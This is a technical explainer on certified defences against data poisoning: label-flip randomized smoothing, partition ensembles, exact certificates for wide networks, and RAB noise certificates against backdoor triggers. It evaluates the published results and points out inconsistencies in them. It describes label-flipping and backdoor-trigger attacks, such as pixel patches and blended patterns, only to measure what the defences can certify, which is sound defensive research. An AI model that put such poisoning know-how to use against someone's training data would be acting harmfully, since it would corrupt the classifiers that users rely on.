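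| 0.0088% (exact) | 4 | 7 |

The smoothed classifier actually keeps its prediction through 15 flips, because 16 of the 31 labels are then still 1. Replacing the Chernoff bound with the exact share adds only one certified flip in either column. The KL formula loses three flips, and most of the remaining shortfall comes from using only the vote share.

Less noise increases the certified radius in this example. With the Chernoff bound and the KL formula, the same 31 labels give a radius of 0 flips at q = 0.4, 3 at 0.2, 4 at 0.1, 5 at 0.01 and 6 at 0.0001. When q is tiny, class 0 wins a vote only if the noise flips 16 labels, so its share of the votes is roughly proportional to q¹⁶. A defender who can calculate that share exactly can determine from it how many flips an attacker would need. As q approaches zero, the tight bound with the exact share certifies the full 15 flips, while the KL formula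 certifies about half as many.

The vote shares are far too small to estimate by counting votes. At q = 0.0001, the KL formula certifies ten flips only if the losing share is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸¹. Rosenfeld and colleagues used a high-precision arithmetic library to handle such small numbers, and found that the optimization required too much computation for q below 0.0001.

### Penalizing large weights

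Some features nearly duplicate each other, and then least squares can produce very large weights, so that a handful of labels decides the score. Rosenfeld and colleagues counter this with a penalty of strength λ on large coefficients, which changes the weights to

w = Z(ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹z,

where I is the identity matrix. The variance of the noisy score is q(1 − q) times the sum of the squared weights. Smaller weights therefore make the votes more consistent, as long as the average score stays clear of 1/2.

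The penalty is set to λ = (1 + q) s² m κ / (2n). Here m is the number of features, κ is the condition number of ZᵀZ, which is large when features nearly duplicate each other, and s² is the total squared error of an unpenalized fit divided by n − m. Only s² depends on the labels, but this makes λ depend on them too, and the certificate strictly holds only for a fixed penalty.

When telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the unpenalized classifier was almost always right on clean data but had much smaller certified radii. The penalty reduced ordinary accuracy somewhat but raised certified accuracy at almost every radius. It made little difference with more than two classes. One suggested explanation is that s² was a poor estimate of the noise there.

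A penalty can also be too strong. With labels of 0 and 1, it pulls every score towards 0, which favors class 0. In the three-label example, each weight becomes 1/(3 + λ), so once λ exceeds 3 the learner predicts 0 even if all three labels are 1.

### More than two classes

With K classes, the defender again changes each label with probability q, and picks the replacement uniformly from the other K − 1 classes. When an attacker changes a label, only the old and new classes change in probability: one falls from 1 − q to q/(K − 1) and the other rises by the same amount. The divergence per flip becomes

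D = (1 − Kq/(K − 1)) log((1 − q)(K − 1)/q),

and the radius is −log(4p(1 − p))/(2D), as before. Rose and Oprea describe the same noise as replacing a label, with probability γ, by a random draw from all K classes, the original included. Their γ equals Kq/(K − 1), so the first factor is simply 1 − γ.

Random noise masks a flipped label less well when there are more classes, because it is less likely to produce the particular wrong label the attacker chose. At q = 0.1, D is 1.76 with two classes and 3.91 with ten, so the same vote share certifies fewer than half as many flips in the ten-class case.

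Least squares now produces one score per class, the sum of the weights of the training examples labelled with that class. For each pair of classes c and c′, a Chernoff bound limits the probability that the noisy score of c falls below that of c′. Depending on its label, each training example adds its weight to the difference between the two scores, subtracts it, or has no effect, so the bound is again a product that Newton's method can minimize. For each class, the algorithm takes the largest of its bounds against the other classes. It predicts the class for which this value is smallest and uses one minus that value as p.

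This proves that after r flips the predicted class still beats each rival, taken one at a time, in most of the noisy copies. A class can do that and still lose the overall vote, which goes to the class that has the highest score most often. To certify the overall vote, the defender can add up the bounds for all K − 1 rivals and use one minus the sum as p. With ten classes and q = 0.012, this lowers the radius by at most about 0.2 of a flip.

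### Where the features may come from

The weights are independent of the labels only if the features are too. Rosenfeld and colleagues warn that features learned from poisoned labels could reduce accuracy. Such features would also break the proof, because false labels could influence the prediction through the features, which the defender has not randomized. The defender could relearn the features from each noisy label set, but that brings back the repeated training.

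A label-flipping attacker can't alter the inputs, so the defender can learn features from the training inputs without their labels. For CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld and colleagues used SimCLR, a method that trains a network to recognize altered versions of the same image. Other features came from outside data. To tell 1s from 7s, they trained a small network on the other eight digits. To tell dogs from fish, they trained a large network on ImageNet after removing the dog and fish images. For film reviews, they averaged word vectors that Google had trained on news text.

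The certificate covers only flips among the labels it counts, so trust in any outside data has to be justified separately. The radius for the 1s and 7s counts flips among the 13,007 labels of those two digits and doesn't cover tampering with the labels of the other eight. Likewise, the dog and fish certificates count flips among 1,800 labels and depend on the rest of ImageNet being untampered. A certificate for a spam filter built on a downloaded language model would not cover tampering with the data used to train that model.

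The certificate is valid even when the features are poor, because the proof assumes nothing about how the data arose or whether the classes are linearly separable. Poor features make the votes closer and the certified radii smaller.

### Sorting the weights instead

A prediction that is a weighted sum of the labels can also be certified without smoothing. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) does this by sorting the possible label flips by how much each lowers the score. Suppose the score is above 1/2. Changing a label from 1 to 0 lowers the score by that example's weight, and changing a label from 0 to 1 lowers it if the weight is negative. The best attack makes the largest reductions first. The exact certified radius is one less than the number of flips this attack needs to change the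 prediction.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove this for kernel regression, a family that includes least squares with a fixed penalty. The same argument covers the class that Rosenfeld and colleagues' two-class algorithm outputs, because the average noisy score is also a weighted sum of the labels plus a constant:

(1 − 2q)(w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ) + q(w₁ + … + wₙ).

For the 31 labels, sorting directly certifies 15 flips, while the published smoothing algorithm certifies 3. Smoothing is therefore less direct and gives a weaker guarantee for this learner, but its proof also works for learners whose predictions are not weighted sums of the labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues say that the smoothing method allows only linear classifiers, but that restriction comes from the Chernoff calculation. The same radius formula works with any learner if there is enough compute to train it repeatedly.

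For a neural network trained end to end, the features depend on the labels, so neither the Chernoff bound nor sorting applies directly. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) gives exact label-flip certificates for sufficiently wide networks. Its computation is practical only for a few hundred training examples, according to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, who developed a faster method. Their method relies on the fact that an infinitely wide network trained on squared error makes the same predictions as kernel regression with a fixed kernel, so each prediction is again a weighted sum of the training labels. The outputs of a real, finite-width network only approach those of the kernel model as its layers get wider. In their main experiments, Mohgaonkar and colleagues also fed the networks features from models pretrained without labels, so the false labels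 could not affect those features.

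## How many flipped labels have been certified in experiments?

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested their label-flipping certificate on five classification tasks. On the easiest task, they certified more than half of the test predictions against 1,000 flips among 13,007 labels. On two ten-class tasks, certified accuracy fell to one half at 100 to 200 flips, although the training sets were about four times as large.

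### Telling 1s from 7s

The easiest task was telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with 13,007 training images and 2,163 test images. A network trained on the other eight digits supplied 50 features per image.

For comparison, Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked an undefended convolutional network. They trained it on clean data, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer on flipped labels. For each test image, they flipped training labels one at a time, starting with those most likely to matter, until the prediction changed. They tried two rankings of the labels, one by how similar the training image was to the test image and one by how much each flip should raise the loss on the test image, and kept whichever attack needed fewer flips.

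| Classifier | 100 flips | 500 flips | 1,000 flips | 2,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, accuracy under attack | 91.6% | 46.7% | 15.0% | 0.7% |
| Smoothed, q = 0.3, certified | 89.2% | 74.7% | 57.3% | 40.9% |
| Smoothed, q = 0.4, certified | 82.5% | 71.5% | 62.8% | 50.7% |
| Smoothed, q = 0.475, certified | 71.2% | 68.7% | 66.7% | 63.8% |

Certified accuracy is a lower bound, but the undefended network's figures are upper bounds because a better attack might need fewer flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues call their attacks rudimentary. These figures therefore don't show which classifier is more robust at 100 flips, but the smoothed classifier is certainly more robust from 500 flips on.

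Raising the noise level q from 0.3 to 0.475 lowers certified accuracy by 18 percentage points at 100 flips and raises it by 23 at 2,000. More noise lets the same vote share certify more flips, but it also moves the average score towards 1/2, the boundary between the classes. The distance to the boundary is multiplied by roughly 1 − 2q, so about 40% remains at q = 0.3 and 5% at q = 0.475. Some images then fall on the wrong side, and the votes on many others become close.

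The results at high noise are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that always answers "1" would have a certified accuracy of about 50% at any radius. At 2,000 flips, the smoothed classifier with q = 0.3 does worse than that. With q = 0.475 it does better, but its certified accuracy hardly changes with the number of flips, as it would if the classifier mostly answered with one digit. The penalty on large coefficients does favor one of the two classes.

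### Less noise for harder tasks

The Dogfish data set has 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, and 600 for testing. With q = 0.0001, Rosenfeld and colleagues certified 81.3% of the test images at 23 flips, which is 1.3% of the training labels, and 51.7% at 100 flips. Against an undefended network, their attack succeeded on over 99% of the test images with at most 23 flips.

More noise made these results worse. At 50 flips, certified accuracy was 71.5% with q = 0.0001, 66.2% with q = 0.01 and 55.7% with q = 0.05. Rosenfeld and colleagues explain that on harder tasks a few flipped labels are enough to change a vote, so heavy noise reduces the votes almost to chance. They suggest using less noise when the unsmoothed classifier is more sensitive to label flips.

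The experiments only partly support this advice, because the noise levels reported for the two tasks don't overlap. The levels run from 0.3 to 0.475 for the digits and from 0.0001 to 0.05 for Dogfish. A much smaller q might have worked better on the digits too, as it did in the example with 31 labels.

With q = 0.0001 and 1,800 labels, 84% of the noisy copies are identical to the original training set. Certifying 23 flips at this noise level requires the losing class to have less than about 5 × 10⁻⁹³ of the vote, even with the tight bound. The Dogfish results therefore depend on the Chernoff bound, and a provider that trains neural networks on noisy labels could not reproduce them by counting votes.

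### Ten classes and film reviews

The remaining tasks were the full set of ten handwritten digits, the photographs of CIFAR-10, and film reviews from the IMDB website that the classifier had to sort into positive and negative. Certified accuracy at the lowest noise level reported for each was:

| Task | Training labels | q | 1 flip | 100 flips | 300 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits | 60,000 | 0.0125 | 56.9% | 52.1% | 33.3% |
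| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.012 | 71.8% | 62.3% | 25.2% |
| Film reviews | 25,000 | 0.01 | 62.7% | 53.9% | 44.1% |

CIFAR-10 has higher certified accuracy than the ten-digit task at 1 and 100 flips, even though photographs are usually harder to classify than digits, probably because its features are better. For CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld and colleagues used the SimCLR features, reduced to 128 numbers per image. For the ten digits, they could not use a network trained on other digits, so they used 30 components from independent component analysis, a simple linear method.

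On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips and stayed above the 10% expected from random guessing up to 427 flips, just under 1% of the labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues give q = 0.12 for this result in their text, but their detailed figures fit only q = 0.012.

Film reviews are the closest of these tasks to spam filtering. The features were noisy because most words in a review have nothing to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. Ordinary accuracy was about 79% at both q = 0.01 and q = 0.1. Rosenfeld and colleagues say that less noise gave higher certified accuracy here too, but their figures show this only at 100 flips or more. At a single flip, certified accuracy was 75.9% for q = 0.1 and 62.7% for q = 0.01.

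These figures may also be imprecise. The test set has 25,000 reviews, yet all seven accuracies reported for q = 0.01 equal a whole number divided by 102, to four decimal places. The figures for q = 0.025 and q = 0.05 likewise fit denominators of 143 and 262. This suggests Rosenfeld and colleagues calculated them on small samples of the test set. With 102 reviews, the margin of error is nearly ten percentage points. That may be why q = 0.05 did worse at one flip than both 0.025 and 0.1.

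### An attack on the smoothed classifier

Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked their own classifier to see how far the certificates fall short of its true robustness. They first flipped the labels that move the score furthest towards the wrong class, which is the best attack on the vote. On the 1s and 7s, accuracy under this attack was less than ten percentage points above certified accuracy, and the gap shrank as they reduced the noise. The gap was similarly small on Dogfish. They attribute it to the Chernoff bound and expect the true robustness to be closer to the attack's result.

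A gap of ten percentage points in certified accuracy can still correspond to many flips. With q = 0.3, certified accuracy on the digits falls by 17 points between 500 and 1,000 flips, so a ten-point gap in that range would amount to nearly 300 flips.

The small gap also suggests that the reported radii come from the tight combinatorial bound, even though the published algorithm uses the KL formula. If they came from the KL formula, the tight bound would roughly double each radius, so the 74.7% certified at 500 flips would hold at about 1,000. Accuracy under attack at 1,000 flips would then be at least 17 points above the reported certified accuracy of 57.3%, which is a larger gap than Rosenfeld and colleagues found. The gap also would not close as the noise shrinks, because the KL radius levels off at about half the true one.

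On Dogfish, the attack succeeded about equally often at every noise level. This is expected because the noise was so small that the smoothed classifier made almost the same predictions as the penalized regression without noise. The noise makes it possible to prove robustness but adds little robustness itself. The large difference between the smoothed classifier and the undefended network must therefore come mostly from other differences between the two models. They used features from different pretrained networks, and the smoothed classifier fitted a penalized regression while the undefended network fitted a logistic one.

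### Exact certificates for wide networks

Later work on label flips has tried to use more information about the learner than its vote share. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2025) introduced LabelCert, a method for very wide neural networks. It treats the attack and the training as a single optimization problem, in which the goal is to find the label flips that push the trained network's score for a test input furthest towards the wrong class.

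Finding the worst set of label flips is normally intractable, because every candidate set requires a new training run. But an infinitely wide network with a suitable loss is equivalent to a support vector machine, a classifier whose training is a convex problem. This classifier measures the similarity between inputs with the neural tangent kernel, which follows from the network's architecture. LabelCert replaces the training run with the equations that any solution of the convex problem must satisfy. This gives a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. If the worst score under the allowed flips still has the right sign, the prediction is safe. Otherwise the solution is an actual attack, which a failed smoothing certificate never provides.

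The program has three yes-or-no variables per training label, and the time to solve it can grow exponentially with the number of labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore concentrated on graph neural networks, whose data sets often have few labels. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network, using information from neighbouring nodes. On a two-class version of the citation graph Cora-ML, they trained with ten labelled nodes per class, so a 5% attack is one flip. Certified accuracy at one flip was 79.1% for the best architecture, APPNP, and 52.8% for GraphSAGE. A plain network that ignored the graph reached 22.7%. At four flips, they could not certify any prediction of any graph network.

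Sabanayagam and colleagues also calculated a collective certificate, which counts how many test predictions stay unchanged when the attacker must choose one set of flips for the whole test set. At four flips, more than 40% of the predictions stayed unchanged for every graph network they compared, while the pointwise certificates covered none. For two of the architectures, the share fell by more than 25 percentage points between one and two flips, but by only 0.8 points between four and five. They don't know what causes this plateau.

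The difference between the two counts also affects how to read Rosenfeld and colleagues' results. Their certified accuracy allows the attacker a separate set of flips for every test image. An attacker who wants to damage the classifier as a whole can poison the training set only once, so they may do far less harm than those figures allow. This distinction doesn't matter to the watch seller, who cares about only one advertisement.

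### Smoothed classifiers inside partition ensembles

Another family of certificates uses no noise. Levine and Feizi proposed in 2021 to split the training set into separate parts, train one classifier on each part, and take a majority vote. Each label belongs to one part, so flipping it can change only one vote. Suppose a mail provider trains 11 filters this way, and ten classify the watch advertisement as spam. The attacker would have to change five votes to reverse the majority, so the provider can certify four flips.

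This count assumes that a single flip is enough to change any filter's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues drop that assumption in a method called EnsembleCert. They first calculate how many flips it would take to make each part's filter choose each class. They then find, in polynomial time, the combination of changed votes that would alter the majority with the fewest flips. If each of the ten filters needs at least 20 flips to change its vote, the attacker needs at least 100, and the provider can certify 99.

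Rosenfeld and colleagues' smoothed linear classifier is one way to get the flip counts for the parts. Mohgaonkar and colleagues ran the smoothing algorithm separately on each part of CIFAR-10 and turned the Chernoff bound for each rival class into a separate number of flips. EnsembleCert then combined these numbers across the parts. Partitioning protects the majority vote, and the noise also protects the individual votes that make it up.

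When the training set was split into a small or moderate number of parts, the ensemble of smoothed classifiers certified substantially more than Levine and Feizi's vote-counting method. But a single smoothed classifier trained on all of CIFAR-10 had significantly higher certified accuracy than the ensemble. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found the same with other kinds of classifiers and ask whether partitioning helps robustness at all.

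A rough calculation suggests why it might not. Suppose a classifier trained on all the labels changes its prediction after F flips, and a classifier trained on a tenth of the labels changes after F/10. If ten of these smaller classifiers vote, the attacker has to change only about half of their predictions, which takes about F/2 flips in total. The total would be similar with 50 or 100 parts. This fits another of their results on CIFAR-10, where the median number of certified flips with support vector machines barely depended on the number of parts until there were so many that one flip could change a vote.

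The comparison with vote counting may be inaccurate because Mohgaonkar and colleagues' appendix gives the two-class radius formula, although CIFAR-10 has ten classes. At q = 0.012, this formula overstates the radius by about half. If they used it in the experiment, it would overstate the radii of both the single classifier and the ensemble. Their order would probably stay the same, but their advantage over simple vote counting would be too large.

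The comparisons that don't involve smoothing don't have this problem. On CIFAR-10 with strongly penalized kernel regression, half of the correctly classified test images withstood 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 flips with 1,000. With a very weak penalty, more parts gave larger radii instead. Partitioning seems to help when single classifiers are fragile and to hurt when they are robust.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified some CIFAR-10 predictions up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, without partitioning the training set. They used a support vector machine regularized so strongly that every training example gets the same coefficient, whatever its label, which let them find the exact radius by sorting the flips. Levine and Feizi's ensemble certified no predictions beyond 500 flips, since changing half of its 1,000 votes is always enough to change the majority.

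### Graphs with few labels

Partition ensembles also need enough labels to divide. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, contrast CIFAR-10 with typical graph data. Splitting CIFAR-10 into 1,000 parts leaves 50 labelled images in each, and Levine and Feizi's method then certifies half of the test images against 392 flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues certified half against only 175 flips.

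The full Cora-ML graph has seven classes. Even with 40% of its nodes labelled for training, dividing the labels into 281 parts leaves an average of four per part, so most classifiers are trained without examples of some classes. With just 80 parts, the ensemble's accuracy without any attack was close to 40%, compared with about 79% for one network trained on all the labels. Using fewer parts gives each classifier more labels but lowers the number of flips that can be certified, because k parts can certify at most k/2 flips when one flip may change a vote.

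Gosch and colleagues solve this by generating extra labels inside each part. They first spread the known labels to neighbouring nodes, then train a network on the result and add its most confident predictions as further labels. Each part uses only its own original labels, so a flipped label still affects only one vote. For label flips, this raised the ensemble's accuracy to around 80% and increased its certified accuracy. The method depends on neighbouring nodes usually belonging to the same class, and Gosch and colleagues say graphs without this property would need a different way of generating labels.

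The exact methods don't easily fill the gap. According to Gosch and colleagues, LabelCert can handle at most 100 to 200 training labels, too few for even their smallest data set. They also say that the faster version by Mohgaonkar and colleagues loses some ordinary accuracy, though Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe its accuracy as competitive.

Label-flip smoothing keeps the full set of labels in every noisy copy, so it would not run out of labels in the same way. But with only 20 labels, each one strongly influences the prediction, and the true radius may be just a few flips however the defender calculates it.

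## How does noise on the training inputs certify against backdoor patterns?

The watch seller's backdoor is an odd reference number in the footers of training messages. Because it changes the texts, the defender has to randomize the training inputs, with or without the labels. Weber and colleagues do this in RAB, released in 2020 and published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023. They treat each input as a list of numbers, such as pixel values or word counts, and add Gaussian noise to every number.

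The attacker adds a pattern δᵢ to each of r training inputs and may relabel those examples as the class that the trigger should produce. The patterns can differ between examples, and the certificate depends on their size but not their appearance.

### From noisy copies to a certified prediction

The defender holds a training set that may already contain triggers, and proceeds as follows:

1. Make N copies of the training set. In each copy, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in every input, and leave the labels alone.
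2. Train one model on each copy.
3. Compute a hash of each trained model's file and use it as a random seed to draw one more noise vector u, with the same σ and the size of a test input. Store u with the model.
4. To classify a test input x, let each model classify x + u with its own u, and count the votes.
5. From the counts, calculate a lower bound on the winner's vote share p_A and an upper bound on the runner-up's share p_B.
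6. Convert these bounds into a radius. Return the winning class and the radius if the radius is large enough, and otherwise abstain.

The defender performs the first three steps once and the last three for every test input. To decide whether the radius is large enough, the defender has to supply limits on the size of the trigger and on r.

When the procedure returns a class, models trained without the triggers would have given the test input the same class. In this comparison, the test input still has its trigger, and the training labels still include any changes the attacker made.

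RAB, as Weber and colleagues print it, uses the same N votes to pick the winning class and to bound its share. Cohen and colleagues used a fresh batch of votes for the bound, but RAB presumably doesn't because that would mean training more models. The stated failure probability of 0.001 doesn't strictly allow for this reuse. A cautious defender with ten classes could divide the 0.001 among twenty bounds, an upper and a lower one for each class. With 1,000 unanimous votes and σ = 0.5, that would reduce the radius from 1.23 to 1.17, so the reuse hardly affects the results.

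### Why the test input gets noise too

Each model is trained only on noisy inputs, so a clean test image differs from its training images. Weber and colleagues found that the models classified clean images poorly, so they added the noise vector u to test images to make them resemble the training images. This helped most on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where certified accuracy at small radii rose from about 20% to about 80%.

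The certificate requires all N votes to come from the same function of the training set and the test input. The hash meets this condition because the trained model completely determines u. SHA-256 turns the model's file into a fixed string of bits, which determines the random number generator's output. Training a model and classifying x + u is therefore another base learner, and the guarantee holds for any base learner. If the attacker's patterns change the model, they also change the hash and u, but the guarantee still holds because the hash is part of the function that the defender smooths.

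The proof by Weber and colleagues suggests that independent random noise on the test inputs wouldn't weaken the bound, although they say it would. The proof allows such noise and compares the cases with and without the attack on the same test input, so the noise has the same distribution in both. It therefore cancels out of the likelihood ratio and leaves the radius unchanged. This agrees with how Rose and Oprea treat randomness inside the learner.

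A defender who can't reproduce a training run exactly may need to treat u as random, which keeps the same certificate. Two training runs on identical data can produce weights that differ in their last digits, for example when a graphics processor adds numbers in a different order. The two weight files then have unrelated hashes, so u is no longer a fixed function of the training set.

### The radius for a whole training set

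Suppose each of the n training inputs consists of d numbers. Written one after another, they form a single vector with nd entries, and the noise forms one Gaussian cloud around it. The attack moves the centre of this cloud by a distance

L = √(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²),

where δᵢ is zero for every input that the attacker left alone.

The argument for a noisy test image carries over to this longer vector, with L as the length of the perturbation. Class A therefore stays ahead if

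L < (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The right-hand side is the total radius, R. With two classes, R equals σ Φ⁻¹(p), which is Cohen and colleagues' formula applied to the whole training set at once.

R limits the combined change, not the number of changed inputs. Rose and Oprea point out that the attacker may spread the change over every training example. With R = 1.23, the certificate would cover an attack on all 60,000 MNIST digits if the change to each digit had a length of at most 0.005.

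If the attacker adds the same trigger δ to r inputs, L equals √r ‖δ‖, and the condition becomes

‖δ‖ < R/√r.

Four times as many poisoned inputs therefore halve the size of the trigger that the defender can certify.

### Faint patterns and bright patches

With 1,000 unanimous votes, the total radius is again 2.46σ, which is about 1.23 for σ = 0.5 and 0.49 for σ = 0.2. The longest trigger that the certificate covers depends on how many images carry it:

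| Poisoned images | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.123 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.016 |

If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a trigger of length 0.123 could change one pixel by about 31 of the usual 255 steps. The noise is far larger, with a length of about 14 on one MNIST digit when σ = 0.5 in each of the 784 pixels.

A visible trigger is much longer than 0.123. If an attacker turns a patch of four black pixels white, each pixel changes by 1, so the patch's length is √4 = 2. This exceeds the total radius of 1.23, so the defender can't certify against the patch even if only one training image contains it. If 100 images contain it, the total length is 20.

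More noise would increase the radius, but for 100 patched images σ would have to be at least 8.1, about eight times the full range from black to white. Adding votes would not be practical either, because at σ = 0.5 covering one patched image would take about 218,000 unanimous models, and covering 100 would take around 10³⁵⁰. Rose and Oprea note that, in general, σ must grow with the square root of the number of poisoned examples, which would ruin the models' accuracy. They avoid this by training on small random samples of the data.

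Text can reach the same limit quickly. If the mail provider represents messages by word counts, adding one new word changes one count by 1, so the trigger has length 1. With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 unanimous votes, the certificate covers that word in one training message but not in two, because the two changes have a combined length of √2, about 1.41, which exceeds the certified radius.

### Uniform noise

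Weber and colleagues also derive a certificate for noise drawn uniformly from an interval of width w. As with uniform noise on a single number, A can lose the share p₀ of the noise that falls outside the shifted range. The runner-up may gain as much, so A stays ahead if p₀ is less than (p_A − p_B)/2. Since the noise is independent for each number, 1 − p₀ is a product with one factor for every number in the training set. The condition is

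1 − (p_A − p_B)/2 < the product of all factors (1 − |δᵢⱼ|/w),

where δᵢⱼ is the change to the j-th number of the i-th input. If any change is larger than w, its factor counts as zero and the certificate fails.

For small changes, the uniform-noise certificate roughly limits the sum of the absolute changes, so it tolerates much smaller changes per image when an attack alters many images. Uniform noise needs a width of 1.73 to match a standard deviation of 0.5. With 1,000 unanimous votes, it covers a change of 0.85 to one pixel in one image, compared with 1.23 for Gaussian noise. If the same pixel is changed in 100 images, the limit drops to 0.012, a tenth of the Gaussian limit of 0.123. With r altered images, the limit shrinks roughly as 1/r for uniform noise and as 1/√r for Gaussian noise.

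Faint patterns that cover a whole image are harder still. If a pattern of length 0.1 is spread evenly over 784 pixels, the absolute changes add up to 2.8. Uniform noise of this width can't certify against the pattern in even one image, whereas Gaussian noise can certify against it in up to 151 images. Weber and colleagues used only Gaussian noise in their experiments because it gave a larger radius.

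### Results with neural networks

Weber and colleagues tested RAB on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on 0.1% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets (60 and 50 images) and 1% of the ImageNette training set. They trained 1,000 models for MNIST (σ = 0.5), 1,000 for CIFAR-10 (σ = 0.2) and 200 for ImageNette (σ = 0.2).

The certificates therefore cover changes to a few dozen images on the first two tasks. Like the label-flip certificates, they don't cover the data used for pretraining. The small training sets also help, because the radius depends on the number of poisoned images, not their share. One percent of 60 images is at most one image, while 1% of the full MNIST training set is 600 images, and the certificates would cover a trigger in all 600 only up to a length of 0.05.

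The attacks used three triggers: a single pixel in the middle of the image, four pixels, and a fixed random pattern blended into the whole image. Each trigger had an L2 norm of 0.1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. That changes the single pixel by about 25 of 255 steps, or each of the four pixels by about 13. The blended pattern changes a typical MNIST pixel by less than one step, and a typical pixel in the larger images by even less. Much of this pattern would disappear if the attacker had to save the images in 8-bit format.

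Weber and colleagues scored the defences only on triggered test images that had fooled an undefended model. An undefended model therefore gets 0% by construction. The last three columns give percentages of those images, and the first two accuracy columns refer to ordinary test images:

| Data | Trigger | Ordinary accuracy, undefended | Ordinary accuracy, RAB | RAB correct | RAB certified | Best removal method correct |
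|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One pixel | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% | 64.3% |
| MNIST | Four pixels | 92.7% | 92.6% | 40.7% | 24.1% | 56.9% |
| MNIST | Blended | 92.9% | 92.6% | 39.6% | 23.1% | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | One pixel | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Four pixels | 59.4% | 56.8% | 42.8% | 24.1% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 60.5% | 56.8% | 42.8% | 24.1% | 28.0% |
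| ImageNette | One pixel | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% | 47.8% |
| ImageNette | Four pixels | 93.7% | 91.5% | 38.4% | 12.6% | 54.2% |
| ImageNette | Blended | 94.8% | 91.8% | 29.9% | 9.2% | 46.3% |

The noise lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points on MNIST and 3.7 on CIFAR-10. In most settings, RAB classified about 40% of the triggered images correctly and could certify roughly half or fewer of those correct predictions. The certified share was lowest on ImageNette, which used only 200 votes.

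The last column gives the best result from three methods that try to find and delete poisoned training images: activation clustering, spectral signatures and the sphere defence. None of them comes with a proof. The best of the three beat RAB on MNIST and ImageNette, but RAB beat all three on CIFAR-10. Weber and colleagues call RAB's accuracy comparable to that of these methods, which is fair on average, but the gap varies widely between data sets.

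Weber and colleagues don't state r, the number of poisoned images, for these results, so it is unclear how many the certified figures allow for. Their algorithm divides the radius by √r, but their definition of certified accuracy compares the total radius with the length of a single trigger. If they divided by √r, the attacks must have been small, since even unanimous votes could cover at most 24 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNette for triggers of length 0.1. If they didn't, the certified figures hold only for one poisoned image.

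### Noise levels and smoother training

In further tests against the blended trigger, Weber and colleagues varied the noise and plotted certified accuracy against the radius. More noise lowered certified accuracy at small radii and raised it at large ones, as it does for test images and for label flips. Each curve also dropped suddenly to zero at some radius, because the number of votes is limited and no prediction can have a larger radius than a unanimous one. This maximum radius is 1.23 for the MNIST setting in the main results, 0.49 for CIFAR-10 and 0.37 for ImageNette.

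The 80% certified on ImageNette with the hashed noise comes from these tests and is hard to reconcile with the 9.2% in the main results. The 80% is for small radii and may also include test images on which the attack would have failed anyway. Comparing RAB with another defence therefore requires checking which test images each figure includes.

Weber and colleagues also tested whether a less sensitive learner would give more consistent votes. They trained the models with DP-SGD, a form of gradient descent that limits each training example's influence and adds noise to every step. DP-SGD did not clearly improve certified accuracy over ordinary training.

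With σ = 1.0, these models had a certified accuracy on MNIST of 99.4% at a total radius of 0.5 and 72.6% at 2.0, under an attack with a single-pixel trigger. But that attack had a success rate of only 0.4%, so there was almost nothing to defend against. It also used triggers of length 1.0 at a poisoning rate of 10%. A total radius of 2.0 covers such triggers in fewer than four images, so on any training set of 40 images or more, the certificates do not cover the attack that Weber and colleagues carried out.

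### Random changes to pixels, labels and the test image

RAB adds no noise to the labels and leaves the trigger in the test image. In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) instead randomized everything a backdoor attacker can change. They joined the training inputs, training labels and test input into one list of discrete values. Each value stays the same with probability 1 − q and otherwise changes to one of the other possible values, chosen uniformly. The defender trains N models on copies of the training data randomized this way, and each model classifies a randomized copy of the test input.

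The certificate comes from Lee and colleagues, who derived it for discrete noise. Its radius is the total number of training pixels, labels and test pixels that the attacker may change. The size of each change doesn't matter, so turning a black pixel white counts the same as making it slightly grey.

Wang and colleagues tried this on MNIST 1s and 7s with only 100 training images and 1,000 test images. They rounded every pixel to black or white and trained 10,000 two-layer neural networks with q = 0.1. On average, the noise flipped 7,840 of the 78,400 training pixels, ten of the 100 labels and 78 of the 784 pixels in the test image. They certified 36% of the test images against two changes.

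A radius of two is too small for most backdoors. The smallest backdoor that uses a false label needs three changes: one pixel in one training image, that image's label, and one pixel in the test image. A radius of two covers only one poisoned pixel in a correctly labeled training image and one pixel in the test image. The four-pixel patch in 100 training images would need a radius of at least 404. A classifier that always answers "1" would also score higher, at about 50%.

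The number of votes also limited the radius. At q = 0.1, certifying three changes requires proving that the losing class has less than 0.0686% of the vote. Even if all 10,000 models agree, the defender can show only that the losing class's share is below 0.0691%, at a failure probability of 0.001. So no test image could have had a radius above two, although about 70 more models would have made three possible. With q = 0.2, 10,000 unanimous votes would certify six changes, but the networks would have to agree after the noise had flipped a fifth of all pixels and labels.

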